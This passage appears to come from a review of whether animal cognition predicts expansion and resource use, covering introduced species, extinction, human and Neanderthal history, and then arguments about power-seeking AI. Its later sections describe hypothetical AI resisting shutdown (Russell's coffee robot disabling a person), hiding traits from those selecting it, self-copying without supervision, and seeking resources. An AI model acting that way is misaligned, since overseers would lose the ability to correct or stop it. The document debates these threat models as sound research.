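Another possibility is that large-brained social mammals hold more land than they need. González-Suárez and colleagues note that animals living in cooperative groups can defend territories much larger than the area needed to feed them. In Alpine marmots, groups with more complex social structures defend more land per animal. This is closer to acquiring resources beyond immediate need than anything in the records of introductions, though the spare land could also be useful in a bad year. Holding spare land would also reduce the number of animals that can live in an area, so a species whose groups are more acquisitive could be less abundant. Nobody has tested whether this explains the link between brain size and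 density, partly because social complexity is hard to measure across many species.

### Home ranges and geographic ranges of carnivores

A species' total use of resources also depends on its geographic range, the whole area where it lives. Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022), in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, compared 124 species of land carnivores and found that those with larger relative brain sizes had smaller geographic ranges (p < 0.001), although they had larger home ranges (p = 0.013), the areas that an animal or its group regularly uses.

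The researchers had expected large-brained species to have larger geographic ranges. They suggest that a large brain helps an animal remember where and when to find food across a large home range, while a small brain needs less energy, which makes it easier for a species to settle where food is scarce. If so, cognition would help individuals use more land without helping the species spread.

The pattern is weak, however, as geographic range and home range together accounted for only 12% of the variation in relative brain size. Both were linked to relative brain size in the dog family, only geographic range was in cats, and neither was in the weasel family. An earlier study of 36 carnivores found no link between relative brain size and home range, though its sample may have been too small to detect one.

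A large home range also doesn't show that an animal takes more resources. The animal may have to travel further because its food is scattered, or it may share the range with others, as wolves in a pack do. This could help explain why large-brained carnivores have larger home ranges without clearly living at lower densities.

Geographic range and success after introduction are different measures, so the result for range need not contradict the finding that large-brained mammals establish more often after people release them. People carry introduced mammals across the seas and mountains that limit the natural ranges of many species, however good those species are at coping with new conditions. Today's ranges also depend on where people have wiped species out, and slow-breeding carnivores may have lost more ground than others.

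### Slow breeding and extinction risk

Several studies have linked large brains to a higher risk of extinction in living mammals. The most detailed, *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues, 2016), covered 474 species. The link is indirect because large-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, and species that breed this slowly are more likely to be threatened.

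van der Bijl (2018), in *phylopath*, repeats part of the analysis to demonstrate a piece of software, and shows how researchers can separate direct from indirect effects. He compared four models:

- Brain size has no effect on extinction risk.
- Brain size affects risk directly.
- Brain size affects risk only through gestation, weaning age and litter size.
- Brain size affects risk both directly and through breeding.

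Each model implies that certain traits are unrelated once others are taken into account. For example, if brain size had no effect on breeding, it should not predict gestation length among mammals of the same body size. It does, so the first two models clearly did not fit the data. The third model received about 70% of the support and the fourth received the other 30%. Gestation and weaning age mattered more than litter size.

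There was no strong evidence that a large brain affects extinction risk except through its link with slow breeding. Large-brained species weren't clearly safer than others that breed equally slowly, although they should be if learning and problem-solving protected mammals from today's threats. In primates, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk.

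Another researcher, Abelson, reached a similar conclusion the same year. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* describes how Abelson compared several hundred living mammals and found that species with larger relative brain sizes were more likely to be endangered. The risk seemed highest for small mammals with relatively large brains, so the pattern isn't just due to large animals, which have large brains and are often endangered.

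### Innovative birds

Birds seem to show the opposite pattern. Ducatez, Sol and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*, used innovation records for 8,645 species and found that more innovative species were less likely to be at risk of extinction. The result held after they allowed for body size, life history, breadth of diet and habitat, migration, and whether the species lives on islands. It also held when they left out species classed as threatened only because of their small range.

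Innovative species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations, according to McGill Reporter's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction*. But innovation protected birds only from habitat changes, not from invasive species or overhunting. Sol told McGill University that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting.

The result is more convincing because the benefit appears only for habitat change. A bird that can switch to new foods should cope better when people clear a forest, but this ability doesn't protect it from hunting. If the link existed only because ornithologists report more innovations in common birds, it should appear for every kind of threat. Some of this reporting bias probably remains.

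### Mammals that survived the Ice Age

Evidence from extinct mammals links larger brains to survival. Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, many of the world's largest land animals died out as the climate changed and people spread. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out in this period with 291 living ones. They estimated brain size from the volume inside the skull.

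The estimated difference in brain size between surviving and extinct species depends heavily on how the researchers allowed for relatedness. At the same body size, survivors' brains were 83% larger with no correction, 53% larger after allowing for differences between orders, and 14% larger with a full evolutionary tree. The difference was significant in all three analyses, but most of the 83% reflects which groups died out. Giant sloths, the armadillo-like glyptodonts and giant marsupials all had small brains for their size, and almost none of their large species survived.

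Those groups lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the extinctions were especially severe. The animals there had never met human hunters, and the climate may have changed more drastically than elsewhere. These animals might have died out even with larger brains, so the 14% difference between close relatives is better evidence of a link between brain size and survival.

In the main extinction model, a brain 14% larger at the same body mass would cut the odds of extinction by almost half. But body mass was a much stronger predictor. A model with body mass alone accounted for 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this only to 84%.

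Brain size had changed at similar rates in the lineages that survived and those that died out, so the survivors probably didn't evolve large brains in response to the crisis. This makes reverse causation less of a problem than it was for island birds.

### Why large brains can both help and harm

These results may be compatible. Cognition can reduce deaths, but large-brained species usually have fewer births, and which effect is larger depends on the threat.

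Suppose the population of a small-brained species can grow by 30% a year in good conditions, while that of a large-brained species can grow by only 8%. Farmers then clear much of the forest where both live. The small-brained species can't find enough of its usual food, and its population shrinks by 5% a year. The large-brained species still grows by 3% a year because its larger brain lets it find new foods in the fields.

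Now suppose the forest stays intact, but hunters kill 15% of each population every year. The small-brained species still grows by about 10% a year (1.30 × 0.85 = 1.105). The large-brained species shrinks by about 8% a year (1.08 × 0.85 = 0.918), which would halve its numbers in about eight years. Its members might learn to avoid hunters, but the population will keep shrinking unless this prevents about half of the deaths.

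This fits the results for birds, in which innovation protected against habitat change but not hunting, but it fits the Ice Age less well. People were hunting many of the animals that died out, so slow breeding should have made large-brained species more likely to go extinct, but Dembitzer and colleagues found no sign of this. That is possibly because they compared mostly large mammals, which nearly all breed slowly, so brain size might have made less difference to how fast the animals bred. Large-brained animals may also have learned sooner to fear human hunters, who were new to them and had only spears. Modern hunters with guns leave animals much less chance to learn.

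The net effect is also hard to work out from these studies because they measured different things. The mammal studies used brain size, while the bird study used innovation. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between the two among introduced birds. A species can have a large brain and the slow breeding that usually comes with it, but still show little of the behaviour that would help it survive a change in its habitat. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare brain size, innovation and breeding speed in the same species, separately for each kind of threat.

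## Humans, Neanderthals and the other great apes

Humans combine high cognitive capacity, a wide range and heavy resource use to a degree that no other species does. Arguments from animals to AI therefore rely mostly on the human case, and their strength depends on how much can be inferred from a single species.

### How much people use

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people appropriated 19% of the potential plant growth on land in 2020. In the paper's model, plants on land would grow by about 62 billion tonnes of carbon a year if nobody used the land. People harvested 10.3 billion tonnes in 2020, including losses and unused parts of crops. Replacing natural vegetation with fields, pasture and buildings prevented another 1.4 billion tonnes of growth. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites an older estimate of about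 33%. The two estimates probably differ because they count appropriation differently.

Crops, grazing, forestry and buildings cover about 64% of the land that Matej and colleagues mapped (84 million of 132 million square kilometres). Cropland covers only 12% of the land but accounts for half of the plant growth that people appropriate.

Appropriated plant growth is roughly 4.3 tonnes of carbon per person a year in Northern America and about 0.7 in Asia. Some of that difference is due to exports, because the figures record where plants grew, not who used them. The rest mostly reflects land, wealth and diet. Resource use can therefore differ severalfold within one species without any difference in cognition to explain it.

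### What one case can prove

Humans show that a species with very high cognitive capacity can spread across the world and take a large share of its resources.

The human case can't show which trait was responsible for human expansion. Humans are intelligent, but they also walk upright, talk, cook and cooperate with strangers. All of these traits evolved in a single lineage, so there is only one comparison, as with the imaginary parrots and quails.

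There is also a selection effect, because only a species with language and science can ask why it became dominant. Any species that asks will therefore be intelligent, even if its intelligence contributed little to its dominance.

We can learn more by comparing humans with their own ancestors and their close relatives.

### Large brains long before the expansion

If large brains were enough to make humans expand, the expansion should have followed soon after brains reached their modern size. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, compiled brain volumes measured from the inside of skulls:

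| Population | Period | Average brain volume | Skulls measured | Where it lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Today | 405 ml | Not given | Equatorial Africa |
| Dmanisi fossils | About 1.9 million years ago | 640 ml | 5 | The Caucasus |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | About 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 | East and Southeast Asia |
| Neanderthals | About 430,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 | Europe and western Asia, as far as Siberia |
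| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | Before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 | Eventually every continent except Antarctica |
| *Homo sapiens*, living people | Today | 1,330 ml | Over 500 | Worldwide |

Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, both larger than today's average. Many researchers count them as early *Homo sapiens*. Tattersall and colleagues are more doubtful, but they accept as *Homo sapiens* a skull from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, that held a brain of about 1,450 ml. People living outside Africa today get most of their ancestry from an expansion that began about 50,000 years ago, so brains of modern size existed for at least 100,000 years before that expansion, and perhaps for 250,000.

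People had left Africa before. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* lists signs of them in Europe about 210,000 years ago, in south-western Asia about 177,000 years ago and in China 100,000 to 80,000 years ago. These groups contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of living people. The later migrants reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, high latitudes by 32,000 years ago and North America by about 16,000 years ago. By the start of the present warm period, nearly 12,000 years ago, humans had colonised every continent except Antarctica, according to *Evaluating refugia in recent human evolution in Africa*.

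The early migrants failed, although their route was probably easier than the one taken in the later, successful expansion. The University of Cambridge reports that the early migrants seem to have left in wet periods, when "green corridors" crossed the deserts of the Sahara and Arabia.

### A wider range of habitats

*Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) examined what had changed, using 479 dated layers, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, from archaeological sites across Africa. It used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and vegetation at each site when people lived there.

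They then compared two models. In the first, people tolerated the same conditions throughout, so the area they could live in changed only with the climate. In the second, the conditions people tolerated could change too. More sites survive from recent times, which could make people's habitats seem to widen, so the researchers thinned out the recent sites to match the older ones. They did this with 100 different random samples, and the second model was clearly better in 91.

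From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly lived in the forests of West and Central Africa, and later in the deserts of the north. This widening of their habitat range peaked about 50,000 years ago, just as the successful expansion out of Africa began. The timing is approximate, because each time slice of the older period contained at most about eight sites, and only two sites in the dataset were in tropical rainforest.

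Hallett and colleagues doubt that a sudden gain in cognition or one new technology was responsible, since complex weapons and signs of symbolic behaviour appear earlier in Africa. Manica, one of the team, told The New York Times (2025) that African populations had come into more contact with each other, which let ideas spread. This is plausible, but the study maps where people lived and doesn't measure how often populations met.

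People may also have moved into harder habitats without becoming keener to expand. Suppose a valley can feed 100 people well, while the edge of a desert can give a few settlers 60% of that ration. Nobody gains by leaving until the valley holds about 170 people, when each gets slightly less food than they would in the desert. People would then spread into the desert with the same appetites and abilities as before. Hallett and colleagues use this kind of model to explain why growing populations expand, though they stress that their results don't show that the human population grew.

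Tattersall and colleagues give cognition a bigger role. They argue that people began to think in symbols around 100,000 years ago, probably after inventing language, and that this made them unbeatable competitors. They also suggest that symbolic thought needs less brain tissue, which would explain why brains have since shrunk by about 11%. The evidence for the shrinkage is fairly thin, since the older average comes from 29 skulls. Even on this account, people had brains capable of language for more than 100,000 years before they used language.

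So brain size didn't trigger the expansion, but some other change in the brain might have. The Jebel Irhoud braincases are long instead of round like ours, and *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* suggests that brain shape, and possibly function, went on evolving within our species. Such a change is less likely to explain the heaviest resource use, which came with farming in roughly the last 12,000 years.

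### Neanderthals

Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of the modern humans who replaced them, probably even relative to body size. Yet the Neanderthal population seems to have been far smaller.

The evidence that Neanderthals lived in small populations comes from their DNA. Everyone inherits two copies of most of the genome, and in a small population the copies are more alike because the parents are more closely related. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) studied a man who lived in Siberia about 110,000 years ago, in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*. His two copies differed at 1.2 of every 10,000 positions, compared with 6 to 8 in early modern humans. The researchers estimate that he and other Neanderthals in the region lived in populations of fewer than 50.

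Neanderthals further west were less isolated. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) found no sign of recent inbreeding in a woman who lived in Belgium about 45,000 years ago, though her genetic diversity was also low. Estimates of the total Neanderthal population cited in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* range from 5,000 to 150,000, at most the population of a small city today.

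### Why Neanderthals disappeared

One explanation is that modern humans were cleverer. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* found that early *Homo sapiens* had a relatively larger cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, than Neanderthals did. Living people with a larger cerebellum for their brain size tend to have better attention, language and working memory, so the difference might have helped modern humans replace Neanderthals.

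Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, tested whether the anatomical differences between Neanderthal and early modern human brains are unusually large. In 9 of 13 brain regions, they found a larger difference between scans of Chinese and American people than between Neanderthals and early modern humans. They estimated that the anatomical differences between Neanderthals and modern humans predict a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations. At that upper limit, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54% of the time.

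This is good evidence against inferring a large cognitive gap from skulls, but it doesn't show that there was no gap. Schoenemann told Live Science that brain anatomy correlates very weakly with cognition (*Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*). With such a weak correlation, differences in brain anatomy would predict only a small cognitive gap even if the real one were large.

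The genetic evidence is also inconclusive. Researchers had proposed that a change in one gene, *TKTL1*, was a major cause of the differences between human and Neanderthal brains. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* identified 62 living people who carry the older version and found that it made little difference to their frontal lobes or overall cognition. This is evidence against *TKTL1* being a major cause, though many genes could still have had an effect together.

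Other explanations attribute the Neanderthals' extinction to their small population. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *Author Correction*, describe an emerging consensus that demography was the main factor. A modest setback can wipe out a small population. In Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals*, the archaeologist April Nowell says that a 1.5% fall in infant survival could have ended the Neanderthals within 2,000 years.

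Neanderthals had already survived at least one crisis long before modern humans settled permanently in Europe. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) found in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* that most late European Neanderthals belonged to one maternal lineage, which diversified about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France. Most of the older lineages had disappeared by then.

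Small populations also tend to accumulate harmful mutations, which could have made Neanderthal children less healthy. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of such mutations over time. Neanderthals may have carried a steady burden of mutations that left them vulnerable, but that wouldn't explain why they disappeared when they did.

Neanderthals might instead have been absorbed by modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* shows how repeated small immigrations of modern humans could have diluted the Neanderthal gene pool until nothing distinct was left. The DNA only partly fits this explanation. Researchers have sequenced the genomes of 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago, and all 13 had Neanderthal ancestry. But none of the 16 sequenced Neanderthals from roughly the last 10,000 years before the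 extinction had recent modern human ancestry, which is odd if immigrants were diluting their groups. Perhaps the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans.

Climate and competition may have added to these problems. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that Neanderthal numbers fell while the area suitable for them stayed stable or grew. It suggests that scattered groups became trapped in worsening habitats, and that modern humans may have kept them out of better ones.

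These causes could easily have worked together, and none requires a large difference in cognition. Neanderthals also did well by at least one measure, since they lasted about 390,000 years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed so far.

### Know-how that no individual could invent

If brains were similar, something else must explain why modern humans did so much better. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that it was culture. People copy what others know, improve it slightly and pass it on, so each generation starts with more than the last. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that many people of fairly weak individual intelligence can, over generations, produce tools and practices far better than any genius could invent alone.

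Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe to eat. A shorter method can leave small amounts of cyanide, which people can't taste but which do serious harm over the years. Someone judging by taste could sensibly conclude that the shorter method works just as well and slowly poison their family, so people do better here by following tradition than by thinking for themselves.

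Henrich also points to European explorers who starved where local people fed themselves. Burke and Wills died in central Australia in 1861 after living partly on nardoo, a fern that local people knew how to prepare safely. Such stories are selected because they end badly, but they show that a modern human brain is often not enough to survive in an unfamiliar place.

Under the cultural explanation, population size and contact between groups would also matter. Suppose that in each generation one person in 10,000 makes a useful improvement to a tool. An isolated group of 50 would wait about 200 generations for an improvement, or nearly 6,000 years. A network of 5,000 people who copy each other would get one every two generations. Even if members of the small group were twice as inventive, they would still wait 100 generations. A well-connected population could therefore improve its tools much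 faster than a scattered one with equal or better brains. Similarly, the size of the cooperating group seems to matter more than individual ability in Argentine ants.

### Culture needs cognition too

Baboons also live in groups and learn from each other, but they have never built up anything like human technology. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* argues that cumulative culture needs particular ways of learning. If people only copied the majority, a better arrowhead made by one person would never spread, so people also have to notice and copy those who are successful or admired.

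Others go further and say that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they adapt to new places mainly by thinking. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes this view, but adds that the human way of life also depends on cooperation and on sharing what others have in mind.

Social networks may shape cognitive abilities as well as depend on them. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that early foragers lived with unrelated people and moved often between camps, and that abilities such as accurate copying and teaching evolved within this network.

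Culture depends on cognition, since learning from others is a cognitive capacity. But this better explains why humans differ from baboons than why humans expanded when they did. The timing of the expansion and the fate of the Neanderthals suggest that, among populations that could already build on each other's knowledge, population size and contact between groups mattered more than differences in individual ability.

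### Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans

Expansion does not seem to rise steadily with cognitive capacity, because the other great apes have high cognitive capacity but small ranges. Chimpanzees and gorillas live only in equatorial Africa, orangutans live only on Borneo and Sumatra, and the numbers of all three are falling. Macaques have much smaller brains, but they live across much of Asia, and one species is on the IUCN list of invasive species.

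Cognition might help a species expand only after it crosses a threshold, such as the ability to build up culture. The apes fit this idea, but they are weak evidence for it because only one living species is above the threshold. The fossil record also makes it hard to place the threshold at a particular brain size. The Dmanisi population reached the Caucasus with brains less than half the size of ours. Some australopiths, earlier African relatives of humans, probably made stone tools even though their brains were only about a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's. Neanderthals stayed rare even though their brains were well above any plausible threshold.

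Slow breeding is a simpler part of the explanation. An orangutan mother typically has one infant every seven or eight years. A population of 100 with 40 breeding females therefore has about five births a year, and it shrinks if more than five animals die in a year. Hunters who kill two or three a year could push it into decline, however intelligent the orangutans are. Slow breeding also links large brains to extinction risk across mammals.

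Women in hunter-gatherer societies typically have children three or four years apart. This is generally a shorter gap than in other great apes, even though human children have larger brains and depend on others for longer. Fathers, grandmothers and others help feed the children, so a mother can have another baby before the last one can support itself. Cooperation may therefore have helped humans expand by raising their birth rate as well as by spreading knowledge.

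Without humans, the apes could also occupy larger ranges than they do today. Orangutans once lived on the Asian mainland as far north as southern China, and the main causes of the apes' decline today are hunting, forest clearance and disease. Their losses are partly due to humans' power over them, which is why gorillas come up so often in debates about AI.

Chimpanzees seem to have the drive to expand. Groups sometimes kill their neighbours and take over part of their land, which gives them more food. Yet the species still occupies only a small part of the world.

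## The argument from animals to AI, premise by premise

Some researchers who expect advanced AI to seek power compare it to humans, while some who doubt it cite orangutans and elephants. Each comparison rests on premises that the animal studies can partly test. Instrumental convergence is a separate argument for expecting resource-seeking, which here means acting to gain resources or access beyond what the task requires. This argument does not depend on how animals evolved.

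### Opposite lessons from animals

The fate of gorillas now depends on humans, whose ancestors split from theirs about 10 million years ago. Our own fate could similarly come to depend on the goodwill of AI far more intelligent than we are, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem (Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*). Richard Ngo's "second species" argument is that humans could become only the second most powerful species if AI systems become better than us at the tasks we use to keep control of the world and do not want to obey us.

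These comparisons are more about power than motive. People clear gorillas' forests because they want the land, not to rule gorillas, and an AI system could likewise do harm while pursuing some other goal.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew the opposite lesson in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors, who were often violent primates, had both. In their view, intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but neither creates a drive to dominate. They suggest that if we had evolved from orangutans or elephants, we might not expect the two to go together. They also argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

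LeCun repeated the main claim in 2023. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects AI to surpass humans in every domain but remain subservient, because the smartest people are not usually in charge and because people will set AI's goals.

Another argument is based on bacteria and plants, many of which multiply until they have used up the resources within reach, unless predators or something else stops them. Neither group has a brain, so this is evidence about what natural selection produces, not about what intelligence adds.

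### The case for expecting AI to take more

The argument that animals give us reason to expect resource-seeking AI has three premises:

1. Species with greater cognitive capacity expand further and acquire more resources.
2. Their cognitive capacity is what causes this.
3. The same cause would operate in AI systems.

The first premise holds only for some comparisons. Birds and mammals with larger brains for their body size establish themselves more often when people release them in new places. But larger-brained mammals tend to live at lower densities, the other great apes have small ranges, and some of the most successful invaders are ants and weeds. The animal studies support a narrower premise, that greater cognitive capacity gives a species a modest advantage over similar species in some situations.

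The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Large brains come with long lives and slow breeding, and researchers haven't established that large-brained birds do better because they innovate more. Human brains reached their modern size at least 100,000 years before humans spread across most of the world, so something else must also have changed.

But the gorilla problem requires only that human abilities, including the ability to build on each other's knowledge, gave people power over gorillas, which is hard to deny. Boudry and Friederich also attribute human dominance mainly to collective intelligence. If AI systems shared what they learned as well as people do, they could have the same kind of advantage even if no single system were exceptionally intelligent.

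The third premise combines two claims, that a capable AI system could acquire resources and that it would try to. The first is plausible, because a system that can solve unfamiliar problems can probably also work out how to get money or computing power. The second doesn't follow from the first.

### The case from orangutans and elephants

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Some highly intelligent animals do not seek dominance.
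2. Intelligence therefore does not create a drive to dominate, which comes from natural selection.
3. Natural selection did not shape AI, so AI will not have this drive unless people build it in.

The first premise is only partly true of the animals that Zador and LeCun chose. They report that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, but males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, but males sometimes fight too. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance depends more on testosterone than on intelligence.

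Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, yet they differ a lot in how much they fight over rank. This contrast is better evidence than the choice of species that the drive to dominate can vary when intelligence does not. It doesn't establish that intelligence never strengthens the drive.

Dominance is also a narrower idea than resource-seeking. A female elephant that neither bullies nor defers to others still eats an enormous amount. A species can also take resources from others without any interest in ruling them. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of Britain, partly by spreading a virus, but nobody thinks the greys set out to dominate the reds.

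The last premise assumes that natural selection is the only likely source of such behaviour apart from deliberate design. LeCun defended this assumption in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that instrumental goals, which an agent adopts as a means to something else, motivate it much less than built-in goals, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance too. But an animal that lives and feeds alone has little to gain from dominating others, so even an orangutan that reasoned perfectly about how to feed itself might leave its neighbours alone. The behaviour of real orangutans therefore doesn't tell us how strong instrumental goals can be.

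### A drive that every species already has

Both arguments face the same difficulty. Every animal species has some drive to feed and breed, because lineages without one died out. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, finds this drive even in bacteria, which change direction when they sense that food is getting scarcer. The drive is far older than brains. Biologists can compare more and less clever animals that have this drive, but they have no clever animals without it to study.

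Suppose the resources an animal gets equal its ability multiplied by its drive, and every species has inherited a drive of 10. A species with an ability of 1 gets 10 units, and one with an ability of 2 gets 20. Now suppose the cleverer species also works out that spare resources are useful, and this raises its drive to 11, so it gets 22. No animal study is precise enough to distinguish 20 from 22, so animal studies would miss the difference that matters most for AI. An AI system with the same ability but no inherited drive would get 2 units if it worked out that spare resources are useful, and nothing if it didn't.

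Animal studies can show what cognition adds to an existing drive, but they provide almost no evidence about whether cognition can create one. Drive can change while ability stays the same, as in Argentine ants and Carib grackles, but those animals already wanted food.

### Where AI differs from animals

Even a strong result in animals might not apply to AI, because several factors that help or hinder large-brained animals work differently in machines.

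Energy is one difference between animals and AI. An animal has to find the food that fuels its brain, whereas people supply an AI system's electricity. Heylighen points out that this supply plays no part in the system's decisions, and that if the power failed, the system would stop. AI therefore avoids an energy constraint that large-brained animals face, which could let more capable systems expand more. But it also has no hunger, the most basic reason that animals look for resources. An AI agent might still seek computing power if it needed more to finish a task.

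AI systems differ from animals even more in how they reproduce. Developers can copy a trained system, and each copy has the original's abilities immediately, without years of growing up. AI therefore avoids slow breeding, the biggest known disadvantage of large brains in mammals, so the animal studies may understate how far capable AI could spread. The number of copies would still depend on the available hardware and who controls it.

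AI also gets its goals differently. Developers train language models to predict human writing and then reinforce the answers that people prefer. Heylighen argues that this training favours usefulness, and even a tendency to flatter users, instead of the selfishness that competition for food produces. That is a good reason not to expect AI to have an animal's drives by default.

However, language models learn from text written by people, who do have evolved drives. Heylighen accepts that the models absorb human values from this text, but expects the effect to be mostly good because published texts usually condemn crimes. Yet people have also written a great deal about ambition, conquest and greed, and Heylighen notes that history is full of coups and fights for power. A model could learn to imitate ambitious people as well as decent ones. This weakens Zador and LeCun's argument, because a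 system can pick up traces of evolved drives without having evolved.

### Natural selection or domestication

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI will undergo natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich describe the argument, natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three because they differ from one another, some are more successful, and developers carry features over from one system to the next. Competition between companies and countries would then favour deceptive, power-seeking systems. These traits could evolve quickly because AI systems can be copied and replaced much faster than animals breed.

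Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept those dogs from breeding. The traits that selection favors depend on who or what does the selecting, and so far people have chosen which AI systems to develop and release.

This is a good reply to the claim that selection must make AI selfish. It also fits the evidence on livestock, which together outweigh humans because people breed and feed them. AI systems could likewise become extremely numerous simply by being useful, without any drive to spread.

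Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, though. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Competing companies might accept risks that none of them would choose alone. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became safer despite fierce competition, because passengers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its developers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft.

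A system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide traits that they would reject. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would already need selfish goals, so deception can't explain where those goals came from. They are right, but the goals could come from flawed training or from reasoning about what is useful. Their argument covers only the drives that natural selection might produce, and they set instrumental convergence aside.

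They agree with Hendrycks about one situation. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. Selection would then favour the systems best at surviving and spreading, and the comparison with wild animals would become much closer.

The last difference is that AI may go beyond the range of abilities found in animals. A trend among birds whose brains differ by a factor of two or three is a poor guide to a system far more capable than any human. A modest advantage might grow once a system can plan over years or build on other systems' discoveries, as it may have in humans. Or extra ability might matter less once a system can already do most of what its situation allows.

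### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Stephen Omohundro set out a version in 2008, and Nick Bostrom set out another in 2012. An agent with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of making paperclips can both use money, computing power and information, and neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off. Either might therefore protect itself and gather resources without any built-in desire to do so.

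In the 2019 debate, Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off first, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the robot will press it even without hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance that someone else would stop the robot, the robot's chance of success would fall to 95%, and it would do better to leave the person alone. LeCun added that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that competent designers would include safeguards, just as they put brakes on cars. Russell answered that companies do give powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing Facebook,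 which LeCun himself said had once maximised clicks and later stopped.

Russell is right that an agent can have a reason to disable someone without any evolved drive, but that reason can disappear when the circumstances change, as Zador argues. Alexander Turner later wrote, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, that the two sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that an agent would learn to seek it, given a particular environment and what we believe about the agent's goals.

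### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem that addresses part of this question. They model the world as a set of states, such as rooms a robot can be in, and a goal as a reward for each state. An agent has more power in a state if, averaged over many possible goals, it can do better from there. They define the power of a state s as:

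power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, and V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

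Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a building with two connected rooms and stay in either one for any length of time. We don't know its goal, so we treat its reward for each of the three states (shut down, in the first room, in the second room) as a random number between 0 and 1.

- **Shutdown:** The robot gets the same reward R at every step, so V is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R. The average of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so the power of shutdown is 1/2.
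- **The building:** The robot's best plan is to go to the better room and stay there. The same calculation gives the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

The robot therefore has more power in the building. Entering is also the better choice for most goals, if only the robot's long-run average reward matters. Assigning rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three places in every possible order gives six goals. Shutdown is best for two of them, and entering the building is best for the other four. If the building had nine rooms, shutdown would be best for only one goal in ten.

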